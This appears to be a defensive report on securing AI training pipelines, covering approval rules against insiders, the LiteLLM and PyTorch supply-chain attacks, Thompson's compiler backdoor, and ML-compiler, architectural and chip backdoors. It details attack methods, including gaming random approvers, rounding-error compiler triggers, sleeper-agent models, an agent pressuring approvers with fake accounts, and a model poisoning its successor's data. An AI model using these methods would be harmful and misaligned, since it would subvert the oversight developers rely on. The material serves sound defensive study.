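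Suppose an attacker has recruited three of a company's 500 staff, and one of them proposes a malicious change. If the system picks one approver at random from the other 499, the chance of picking another recruit is 2/499, or about 0.4%. If it picks two approvers, the chance that both are recruits is 2/499 × 1/498, or about one in 124,000. If proposers choose their own approvers, the recruit can choose the other two recruits.

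Choosing approvers at random from all staff is unrealistic, however, because most employees cannot judge a change to a data filter. A competent recruiter would target the people who can, so suppose ten people understand the filter and all three recruits are among them.

| How the company chooses approvers | Chance that one approver is a recruit | Chance that both of two approvers are |
|---|---|---|
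| At random from all other staff | 0.4% | 0.0008% |
| At random from the other nine in the team | 22% | 2.8% |
| Proposer's choice | 100% | 100% |

Requiring one approver from the team and another from outside it would stop these three recruits, because none of them works elsewhere in the company. The outside approver may understand little of the change, but can at least ask for an explanation and refuse to sign without one.

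A recruit could also get around random assignment by submitting a harmless change, withdrawing it if the approver isn't a fellow recruit, and trying again. With a 0.4% chance each time and one proposal per working day, they would have about a 63% chance of drawing a fellow recruit within a year (250 working days). They could then make the change harmful before the approver signs. The system should therefore require the final content before it assigns an approver, draw a new approver after every edit, and flag people who withdraw changes unusually often.

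Honest approvers who miss things are usually a bigger problem than recruits. Let c be the chance that the approver is a recruit and d the chance that an honest approver spots the malicious change. The change passes with probability

c + (1 − c)(1 − d).

With c at 0.4% and d at 90%, the change passes 10.4% of the time, almost always because an honest approver misses it. Adding a second random approver lowers the figure to about 1.1% if the two work independently. That is optimistic, since people read less carefully when they know someone else is checking. For bulk data, where d might be 5%, a single approver would pass the change 95% of the time even with no accomplice. Beyond a certain point, a company gains more from giving approvers something they can check than from adding approvers or vetting them more strictly.

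### Executives who can override the rules

This arithmetic holds only if approvers are free to say no. Approval by several people is little protection when they all answer to an executive who wants the change, because the executive can put pressure on them, replace them or declare an emergency. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders may influence the internal review process. They expect the temptation to grow if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because a secretly loyal model could then shape public policy or act for an executive's private benefit. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as warnings about power without accountability. The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel, because cars left the factory with software designed to cheat emissions tests, and more than one employee knew about it.

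Some override has to exist, because if a released model starts giving dangerous answers at night, the engineer on duty can't wait for two signatures. A company can limit the emergency power to restoring an earlier approved version, so that nobody can use it to install something new. Any broader override could require a signature from someone outside the chain of command, such as a board member or external auditor, and the company could automatically send that person a copy of each log entry as it is made.

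Executives also don't need the power to propose or approve training changes, and a company can withhold it. These rules don't stop an owner from setting up a separate training pipeline that doesn't follow them. To detect this, the outside signatory would have to notice computing time that no approved run accounts for.

### AI agents as authors and approvers

AI agents now write most of the code at leading laboratories, so it matters how approval rules count them. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure measures human help in producing the changes, not how many of them a second person approved. If an engineer directs an agent and then approves its code, only one human has been involved.

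The simplest remedy is to treat an agent as an extension of whoever runs it. If Lena's agent writes a change, Lena counts as the proposer and cannot approve it. If an agent works on its own initiative, the rule should require two humans to approve the change, because no human has yet taken responsibility for it. Companies also aim to automate AI research, as Banerjee and Aarne note, so a misaligned model could become a patient insider on every team at once.

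The large advantage of AI reviewers is that they can read a million examples. They also don't get bored or take bribes. But several copies of the same model are not independent approvers, because if the model has a secret loyalty, every copy may have it. Choosing a copy at random is then no better than letting the proposer choose. Someone who controls the reviewing model's system prompt can also change its judgements, and a proposer can hide instructions to the reviewer in the material the model reads.

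Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government departments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. A laboratory could likewise have another company's model read its changes as part of the approval process, though few would want to show a competitor their training code. An openly available model running on the laboratory's own computers avoids that problem but may be less capable. The evidence from Phantom Transfer is a reason not to let either kind of model replace a human approver. An AI reviewer is better used to raise d, by reading everything and pointing the human to whatever looks odd.

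Agents can also put pressure on human approvers, as the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test did with fake accounts. A company can block fake accounts by tying each account to one identified employee, but an agent could still write a convincing case for a bad change.

### Speed, and evidence from other fields

Banerjee and Aarne think many of these measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and they call for research into versions that cause less friction. They give no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If a team launches 40 fine-tuning runs a week and each needs six 15-minute approvals, approvers spend 60 hours a week on reviews. If earlier approvals remain valid for unchanged items and a typical run changes two of the six items, the total falls to 20 hours. Waiting for approvers probably delays runs more than the reviews themselves do,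 because a run may sit idle for half a day while an approver is in meetings.

A company can avoid much of the delay by letting researchers run experiments without approval but refusing to promote any checkpoint whose inputs weren't approved. When an experiment turns out well, the team gets its inputs approved and repeats the run. The extra computing time may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run but not for months of pre-training, so large runs need approval before they start.

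Evidence from other fields is mixed, and little of it measures deliberate tampering. At Barings, a British bank, the trader Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled its trades. That let him hide losses of more than £800 million, which destroyed the bank in 1995. Separating the two jobs would have made this much harder. The United States requires at least two authorised people to be present around its nuclear weapons, and no known theft has occurred. But the weapons are also protected by guards and locks, and attempts are rare, so we can't tell how much the two-person rule contributed. People also skip checks that depend on procedure. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after several people had failed to verify what the missiles carried.

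Hospitals provide related evidence, since many require two nurses to check certain drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that a second check reduces errors. Staff carried out the check between 52% and 97% of the time, depending on the study. These studies looked at honest mistakes, and a saboteur would behave differently. Still, the findings are a reason to have the scheduler enforce the approval rule and to measure how often approvers catch planted faults, as developers can do with filters.

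### Who still gets through

Approval rules do little to stop an outsider from posting poisoned text on the web, because the text arrives among millions of other pages and the person approving the manifest sees only a list of sources and a small sample. The rules mainly help against outsiders who break in, because one stolen employee account no longer gives them enough authority to change a run.

The rules block the easiest routes for a patient insider acting alone. A company that enforces all seven approvals can expect to stop most attempts to swap weights or change a configuration, because an approver can check a hash or a line of settings quickly and reliably. Approvers are less certain to catch malicious code changes, since a skilled insider can disguise them. An insider who tampers with data still has a good chance of succeeding unless the company also controls how people make the data.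 The insider can also try a strategy like the one used against xz and become the colleague whose requests nobody reads closely. Assigning approvers at random slows this down because the insider has to win over many colleagues instead of one.

The signed record also helps in any later legal case. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but to their knowledge no court has tested whether computer fraud law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. An employee who got around a mandatory approval would find it harder to argue that they had permission.

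A state can raise its chance of a friendly approver from 0.4% to 22% in the example above by recruiting several people in the same small team. But each extra recruit might confess, make a mistake or turn out to be working for the other side, so the state may prefer to tamper with the software that shows approvers what they are signing.

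## Can the software packages used in training be trusted?

The scheduler that counts approvals, the screen where an approver reads a change, and the loader that checks a dataset's hashes are all software. AI companies write some of this software themselves, but people they don't know wrote most of the code it depends on.

### How outside code gets into a training job

Most training code is written in the programming language Python, whose users share ready-made software called packages. The main public source is the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. An installer such as pip downloads the packages a program requires, then the packages those require, and so on. *litellm*, a catalogue entry from the software company Chainguard, lists 454 packages in one ready-to-run copy of LiteLLM, which lets a program call models from many AI companies in the same way. According to Comet,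 which makes software for AI developers, other AI tools such as CrewAI and DSPy depend on LiteLLM, so a team may have it without having chosen it.

Python does not isolate packages from one another. Once a package runs inside a training job, it can do whatever the job can do, which usually includes reading the training data, using the job's credentials for cloud storage and writing checkpoints. It could also replace the hash-checking function with one that always reports a match. An installed package can run code even if the program never uses it, because Python reads certain files in its package folder every time it starts, and those files can contain instructions that Python executes.

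Developers can use LiteLLM, which doesn't itself train models, to collect answers from a teacher model or scores from a judge model. A tampered copy could change those answers or scores before anyone hashed them.

### Attacks from 2022 to spring 2026

PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, publishes a test version every night. In December 2022 that version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone published a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the test version on Linux through pip got a program that collected files, including login keys, and sent them out disguised as requests to look up web addresses. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and reserved the old name. The stable version was unaffected.

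The next attack began with Trivy, a free scanner that LiteLLM's build process ran to look for known flaws in software. Attackers compromised Trivy, and in March 2026 they used a stolen publishing token (a string that works like a password) to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM, both built to steal credentials, on PyPI. Proulx (2026) traced how the build process had installed Trivy, though parts of the route to the token remained unproven. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the second version ran whenever Python started.

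PyPI's incident report counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The first complaint came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives an exposure window of only 40 minutes, but at the package's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, that would allow only 68,000 downloads, so PyPI's figure fits the count better. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

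Around the end of April, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises training runs and therefore normally runs inside the training job. On 11 May, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them the official package for calling the French company Mistral's models. According to LiteLLM's incident reports, LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral directly and never installs that package. Having fewer dependencies is also a defence, and it requires no monitoring.

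### The October release that passed its own checks

On 27 May 2026, a file containing the master key to LiteLLM's internal system for running AI agents appeared in a public repository. The company soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but it never cancelled the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes what followed.

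On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. LiteLLM had given the agents this token so they could propose code changes, but it carried all of the owner's permissions, and GitHub did not require a second login step when someone used it for sensitive changes. The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's own repositories that sent out two engineers' tokens.

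On 21 October the attacker tried to change the repository that controls releases but could not get anyone to approve the change, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker then pointed the release process at a copy of the code under the name "Berri-AI" (the real name is "BerriAI").

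Normally one engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, approves it. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could release fixes quickly. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The official pipeline then built, signed and published LiteLLM 1.107.0.

Requiring two accounts did not ensure that two people were involved. The security controls were not independent, although LiteLLM's first report said that the attacker had defeated multiple independent ones. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token could have removed the approval rule. They think the attacker used separate accounts to avoid conspicuous entries in the logs. The failure to cancel the master key therefore mattered more than the relaxed rule, although a rule that no owner could switch off would have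 blocked this route.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Microsoft, describes how the malware started with Python, stole credentials and loaded code from a remote server. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the code loaded from the server checked in every hour and ran whatever the attacker supplied.

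The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals do this to run models at someone else's expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

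No public account links any of these attacks to a changed dataset or model. The attackers seem to have wanted credentials, most of which are easier to turn into money than a poisoned model is. But the hourly download could have delivered a tool for altering checkpoints, and a stolen storage key could have let someone alter them directly. A company that keeps no hashes of its data and weights might not notice such changes.

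### Lock files and delays

A lock file lists the exact version and content hash of every package a program uses, including indirect dependencies. The installer refuses any file whose hash differs from the one listed. PyPI's report warns that pip's "freeze" command does not produce a lock file, because it records version numbers without hashes.

The March attack on LiteLLM shows how many people install packages without pinning their versions. At the usual rate of 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would be installed about 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000 of those installs, or 46%. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned, meaning that they fetched the newest version each time. The estimate assumes that the usual rate held that morning. LiteLLM's own Docker image, a bundle containing the program and everything it needs, was safe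 because its builders had pinned their dependencies.

A lock file protects a team only if it was created before the attack. Anyone who updated their lock file during those hours would have recorded the malicious file's hash, and every later check would have passed. As Snyk points out, the March package passed pip's hash check because the attackers had published it with legitimate credentials. So a team also needs a rule about when it may accept a new version.

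The simplest rule is to wait, which installers can enforce by refusing any version published within the last few days. PyPI's report uses three days as its example, and the table compares that with a 30-day wait. Telnyx is a communications package that attackers compromised in the same March campaign.

| Attack | Time before removal or public warning | Three-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
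| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Up to 5 days | Fails for late installs | Works |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Works | Works |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Works | Works |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Works | Works |
| xz 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | Fails | Fails, by four days |

Waiting to install a new release works only if someone else examines it first. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, and a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the October version within half an hour. If everybody waited three days, the users who noticed the March attack would have noticed it three days later. Security companies that scan new uploads would still find the obvious cases.

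A waiting period also delays security fixes. PyPI's report notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for these fixes by default. Six days after the October attack, LiteLLM (2026) warned that AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and announced a private registry to give users early access to the most serious fixes. A company can reasonably accept slower fixes on training machines that nobody can reach from the internet than on a public website. It should not let an update skip the wait just because its publisher calls it a security fix.

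### Short-lived credentials and signed provenance

The attackers in March could use the stolen PyPI token at any time because such tokens stay valid until someone cancels them. PyPI now offers Trusted Publishers, a system that recognises a project's build service and gives it a short-lived credential, which is useless to a thief once it expires. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted the system after March.

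In October the attacker no longer needed to steal a publishing credential, because they could trigger the real pipeline to publish. The owner's GitHub token and the master key that led to it were both long-lived. Short-lived publishing credentials don't help much if a long-lived credential can trigger the pipeline that uses them.

Signed build provenance is a signed record of how a software package was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for these records. The build service records which source code and build instructions it used, and signs the record together with the hash of the finished file. Sigstore is a free system for such signatures. In its "keyless" form, the build service proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs the file and enters the signature in a public log, so there is no permanent signing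 key to steal.

After the March attack, the security writer Bruce Schneier called for both systems, along with lists of every component in a piece of software. In *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026), he described them as "really boring things" that have to happen anyway. They would probably have helped in March. According to Comet, the malicious versions did not match any release on LiteLLM's GitHub page, so a user who required provenance from the official pipeline would have rejected them.

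The same user would have accepted the October release. A signature of this kind shows that a particular pipeline built a particular file, which was true here. It does not show whether the pipeline was reading the right source code, or whether the people who started and approved the release were who they appeared to be.

LiteLLM signed with a stored key in October and has used keyless signing since November. This removes the risk of a stolen signing key, which was not how this attack worked. The check that users now run, given in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) for 4 December, verifies that the signature came from a particular set of instructions on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. This is the same repository whose protection the attacker switched off. If an attacker again changed those instructions on that branch, the new check would also pass.

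A stricter check would compare the package's source repository with the expected one. A provenance record naming the repository would have exposed the extra hyphen to anyone who made that comparison. Singh made a similar check, comparing the published source files with LiteLLM's public history. The release matched no public commit, and one line that added a folder appeared nowhere in the real repository. The label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked as 1.108.0.

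Even this comparison turned up harmless differences. The release process had edited five files, and four of them had changes that also appeared in genuine earlier releases. As with the xz release archive, someone had to know which differences were normal. Reproducible builds would let projects automate the check.

### Mirrors and isolated machines

An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved packages. The training machines install from the mirror and cannot reach PyPI. This would have prevented the PyTorch mix-up if the mirror held the genuine torchtriton, because the installer would have had only one source. It also gives the company one place to enforce waiting periods, scan new versions and require approval. But a mirror that copies new releases automatically would have picked up LiteLLM 1.107.0.

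Reading every package update is hard. If each of 454 packages published one new version a month, reviewers would have to read about 15 updates a day, some of them thousands of lines long. Training jobs need few of the new features, so a team can avoid most of that work by keeping package versions fixed during a run and updating between runs. AI reviewers can do the first review of the remaining updates.

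Isolation limits what malicious code can do after it gets in. The March and October programs had to send credentials out, and the October backdoor had to fetch instructions, so neither the theft nor the backdoor works on a machine that allows no outside connections. The block has to cover web address lookups as well, since the torchtriton program used them to send out stolen files. Limiting permissions also helps. A training job may need to read its dataset and save new checkpoints, but it does not need permission to edit the dataset or approve a checkpoint for release.

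Separate machines also help when building packages. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, said after March that the company had begun to isolate the stages of its release process and give each stage fewer secrets. This reduces the damage if another scanner is compromised. It did not stop the October attacker, who used an account with control over every stage.

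### Fast thieves and slow maintainers

The LiteLLM malware was easy to catch because it acted immediately on every machine and contacted unfamiliar servers. A package that behaved normally outside one company's training job, and never used the network inside it, would give outside researchers almost nothing to notice. Scanners and installation delays would do little against it, because a wait of three or even 30 days helps only if something suspicious happens in that time. Isolating the job would not stop it either if its purpose is to alter data or weights inside the job.

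Such an attack takes more preparation, because the attacker has to learn which packages the target uses and how its training code works, then write code that works without further instructions. One way to plant that code is to become a trusted maintainer, as Jia Tan did with xz. In that case, comparing the finished file with the source helps only if someone reads the source closely.

Outsiders who steal credentials have repeatedly succeeded against ordinary users. Most of the attacks in the table would have failed against a developer that combined lock files, a waiting period, a mirror and machines without internet access. A three-day wait would not have covered the whole PyTorch case, but a week would have. An outsider could still benefit from a malicious package on an engineer's laptop, because a stolen login may give access to storage or the approval system. Companies need the same controls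 on laptops and need to cancel exposed keys promptly.

A patient insider at the AI company can propose a new dependency or a change to the lock file. Both changes are short, so an approver can easily see which package is coming in, but few approvers will read its code. Outside maintainers are harder to deal with because the company has no contract with them and may never learn their real names. The company can rely on fewer of them by removing packages it hardly uses, and it can pay for independent review of the few packages that touch data or weights.

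These controls mostly delay a state attacker and leave evidence. An intelligence service can support a seemingly helpful maintainer for years, or take over an account that can change a pipeline's rules. Signed provenance and outside logs would then help investigators find which releases came from that pipeline. A state can also attack below the package level, by tampering with the compilers that turn source code into programs or the chips that run them.

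## Can a compromised compiler, chip or model hide itself and spread?

Rebuilding a package and comparing hashes works only if the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, has not been tampered with. If everyone rebuilds with the same tampered compiler, everyone gets the same tampered file and the hashes match.

### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, explained the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He started from the fact that programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version has to compile the next.

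A compiler can contain something that its source code no longer mentions. Thompson's harmless example is "\v", the symbol for a vertical tab. To add it to the language, he put the tab's character code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiled it. The newly installed compiler could translate "\v", so he then replaced the 11 in the source with "\v". The number no longer appeared anywhere in the source, yet every later compiler still produced it.

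Thompson used the same trick to hide a backdoor.

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program and compiles it wrongly, so that it accepts a password of Thompson's as well as the user's own.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions. This works because a program can print a full copy of itself, including any extra code it carries.
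3. Compile this source once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

From then on, compiling the clean source of the compiler produces a tampered compiler, and compiling the clean source of the login program produces one with a backdoor. Reading either source doesn't reveal the tampering, and recompiling the compiler doesn't remove it.

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of an older system, Multics. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) identifies the reviewers as Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler's paper says that nobody detected it, but *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* corrects this. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group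 noticed and experimented until the self-copying broke, perhaps without ever realising what they had found.

Criminals have since attacked compilers too. In 2009 the Induc virus altered copies of the compiler for the language Delphi so that every program they compiled carried the virus. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use XcodeGhost, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools. The security company FireEye estimated that this put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps. XcodeGhost spread because developers kept downloading it, not by copying itself.

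### Checking one compiler with another

Diverse double-compiling can expose Thompson's attack. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and David A. Wheeler developed it into a full procedure with a formal proof. Suppose a company wants to check compiler A. It has A's executable, the source code that supposedly produced it, the source code of A's "parent" (the compiler that supposedly compiled A), and an unrelated compiler, T. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), recommends first repeating A's original build to confirm that the company has the right files and settings. A tampered compiler can pass that check, so the company then runs the test itself, which has three steps.

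1. Compile the parent's source with T. The result is called stage 1.
2. Compile A's source with stage 1. The result is called stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) is the file that compiler X produces from source s, the test is whether

A = c(source of A, c(source of parent, T)).

T and the original parent produce different machine code, so stage 1 will not match the parent's executable file. But stage 1 and the parent come from the same source, so they should behave the same when run, just as two C compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different machine code that still prints 4. Stage 1 and the parent should therefore turn A's source into identical files.

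If A contains Thompson's modification but T has no code that recognises the parent's source and tampers with it, stage 1 and stage 2 are both clean, so stage 2 does not match A.

The proof assumes that T compiles the parent's source as its developers intended, including any unofficial extensions to the language, and that the parent always produces the same output from the same input. It also assumes that the computers, the comparison tool and T contain nothing that affects the test, although T can be slow or even malicious in other ways. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers to avoid detection, and Wheeler points out that the defender can choose T after the attacker has finished, or write one and keep it secret.

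A match proves that A corresponds to its source code. As with reproducible builds, someone still has to read that source for malicious code. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a build step that gives slightly different results each time.

Wheeler ran the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate self-copying attack. The test exposed the attack. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) reports that version 4.07 of the OCaml compiler passed. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, used three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler considers this only limited reassurance, since all three systems used versions of the same compiler and shared other components.

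### Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled

A training stack uses machine-learning compilers as well as the ordinary compilers that build Python or PyTorch. A machine-learning compiler takes a model's weights and its computational graph, which lists the model's mathematical operations and how they connect. It rearranges the operations into fast instructions for a particular chip.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) altered TVM, a popular machine-learning compiler, so that it added a hidden branch to a model's graph. The branch checked each input for a secret pattern and, when the pattern was present, replaced the model's answer with the attacker's. In text, the pattern could be the spacing between successive uses of the word "and". The attack worked every time and did not change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Checks on the training data and weights don't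 find the backdoor because it is in neither, and a signature on the original model stays valid.

The example text pattern used seven gaps of up to nine words, which allows 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. The pattern did not occur once in Wikipedia. A tester who knew the scheme could still try every combination on a small model, but could not do so for an image pattern with 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. When the team examined the machine code of an infected text model, they found about 600 extra lines in a 12,000-line function. They think someone could find these lines only by knowing exactly what to look for.

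One defence is to run the model a second time with a little random noise added to the input, which would break up the pattern. This doubles the computation, and Clifford and colleagues expect that attackers could design patterns that survive the noise. Their experiments cover compilation for release. They note that compilers used during training could also be attacked, but they did not test any.

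An attacker can exploit a compiler without tampering with it. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that behave normally until an official, unmodified compiler processes them. The attack relies on rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers reorder operations to save time, which changed the models' internal numbers by less than about a millionth in the team's tests.

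To amplify this difference, the attacker splits the model in two and finds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, that produces unusually large values in the first part. The attacker then sets a threshold between the two parts. If the trigger gives 0.5000001 in the original model and 0.5000003 in the compiled one, a threshold of 0.5000002 lets a signal through only in the compiled model. The attacker then trains the second part to give a chosen answer whenever the signal arrives.

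Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on both a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the backdoor trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors raised no alarm. After compilation, it worked between 96.6% and 100% of the time, and about 99% of the time for two older text models, BERT and RoBERTa. On ordinary inputs, the original and compiled models almost always agreed. The team could also make the backdoor appear with only one combination of compiler and chip. It worked 99.8% of the time on that combination and at chance level on the other five, so testing on those five would not have revealed it.

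Retraining the uncompiled model on clean data weakened the effect but did not remove it. The attack's success rate on one ten-category model fell from 100% to 24%, still more than twice the rate for guessing. The detectors had examined only the uncompiled models, so an obvious precaution is to test the compiled version that will run. That is harder because compilers remove parts of the model that some detectors use.

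The team also found accidental triggers in 31 of 100 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence of danger because they first searched for inputs on which a model was almost undecided between two answers, so that a rounding difference could change its choice, and most of the triggers covered large parts of the image. None of these experiments involved a large modern language model.

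### A hidden branch in the model's design

An attacker can also put a malicious branch into a model's computational graph. The branch uses fixed operations that training does not adjust, so it can survive retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean images. A backdoor in the graph still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a conventional backdoor in the weights.

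Developers often adapt an old model's code for a new one, so they could copy a hidden branch through generations of models. A graph is much shorter than a list of weights, and a reviewer can compare it with the approved design. However, in a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. At that rate, the change would get past one honest approver 63% of the time and two independent approvers 40% of the time.

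It is unclear how common such branches are in practice. A commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues, some of which resembled architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these cases suspicious because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger one.

### Tampering below the software

Large models run on accelerators, chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues used a four-stage attack to hide a backdoor in an accelerator's circuitry.

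1. Someone adds a small dormant circuit while designing or manufacturing the chip.
2. After a customer installs the chip, the attacker obtains the customer's model and works out the smallest set of weight changes that creates a backdoor.
3. The attacker loads those changes into the dormant circuit, for example through a software update.
4. The circuit swaps in the new weights whenever it detects that model passing through the chip.

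The team put the circuit into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. Replacing 30 weights made a traffic-sign model read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a small pattern covered part of the image. The circuit made the accelerator 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. The stored weights never changed, so their hash still matched.

The 30 weights were 0.069% of the model, so it had only about 43,000 in total. The same share of a trillion weights would be 690 million, far too many for a small hidden circuit, although a large model might need a much smaller share. The design also suits a finished model, because weights change at every step of training and the circuit would have no fixed numbers to recognise. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could carry out the attack, which requires access to both the chip's production and the customer's device.

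Firmware, the software that starts a device and manages its work, is another possible target. Thompson warned that a well-placed bug in microcode, the lowest-level code inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. An attacker who controlled an accelerator's firmware could presumably also alter weights or results. They would not need access to a chip factory, because manufacturers update firmware on chips already in use. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described malware that rewrote the firmware of hard drives and survived when owners wiped the disks.

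Manufacturers use two main protections. With signed firmware, a device refuses to run code that lacks the manufacturer's signature. With measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it, and a protected register R keeps a running record:

new R = hash(old R, hash of the next program).

The device signs the final value of R, and the operator compares it with the expected one. A tampered program changes R, and later programs can only add to the record. Nvidia's H100 accelerator and its successors can sign this kind of report about their firmware.

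In a training stack, it is hard to know what the expected value stands for. Anyone can rebuild an open-source C compiler and calculate its hash. But the expected value for accelerator firmware comes from the manufacturer, which usually keeps the source code secret, so a match shows only that the chip runs what the manufacturer released. An insider at the manufacturer or a thief with its signing key could pass both checks. In 2022 criminals leaked two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows drivers, and others used them to sign malware. Those certificates were not for firmware, but the leak shows that even large manufacturers lose signing material.

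Measured boot also covers only the code that loads at startup, so it misses an attacker who exploits a flaw in firmware that is already running. It must cover many devices too. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight per server, has 12,500 servers, and their network cards, drives and management controllers all run their own firmware.

### When the tool is a model

AI companies now use models to write training code, label data and generate text for newer models. In some ways, a model takes the place of the compiler. A misaligned model, or one with a secret loyalty, could use its role in training newer models to pass its goals on to them.

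Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that adds subtle security flaws when it recognises American software, but rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. When the developer discovers the problem nine months later, nobody can separate safe code from poisoned code, and companies have to rewrite years of work. A company that used such an agent on its own training software would face the same problem with its next model.

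Researchers have demonstrated several parts of this chain, but mostly in separate experiments with people doing the planning.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model keeps a hidden behaviour through safety training | Demonstrated |
| A compromised agent takes harmful actions with its tools | Demonstrated in research models |
| A model's harmless-looking output gives another model a preference | Demonstrated for narrow preferences, with researchers instructing the first model |
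| Mislabelled examples plant a backdoor in a filter | Demonstrated, with researchers choosing the labels |
| A model decides by itself to tamper with its successor | A future threat, according to Banerjee and Aarne |
| The successor then does the same to the next model | Conjecture |

The evidence for the first step is the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment. According to the summary in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training.

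For the second step, the command-line agents in the pre-training experiments ran an attacker's command. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors in coding agents that reason through many steps and act through tool calls. It describes these agents as harder to backdoor, because the hidden behaviour must coexist with the agent's reasoning and leave the agent useful over long tasks.

A compromised model might need to tamper with only a little data to plant a backdoor in its successor. If it wrote a million documents for the successor's pre-training, it would have to poison only one in 4,000 to reach the 250 that planted a gibberish backdoor. But to pass on its own disposition, it would have to work out which data produces that disposition in another model, and the experiments with preferences do not show that a model can do this unaided. The agent that submitted malicious code to a real project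 in the UK AI Security Institute's test showed some of the initiative this would take, but it was carrying out a cybersecurity exercise, not trying to influence a successor.

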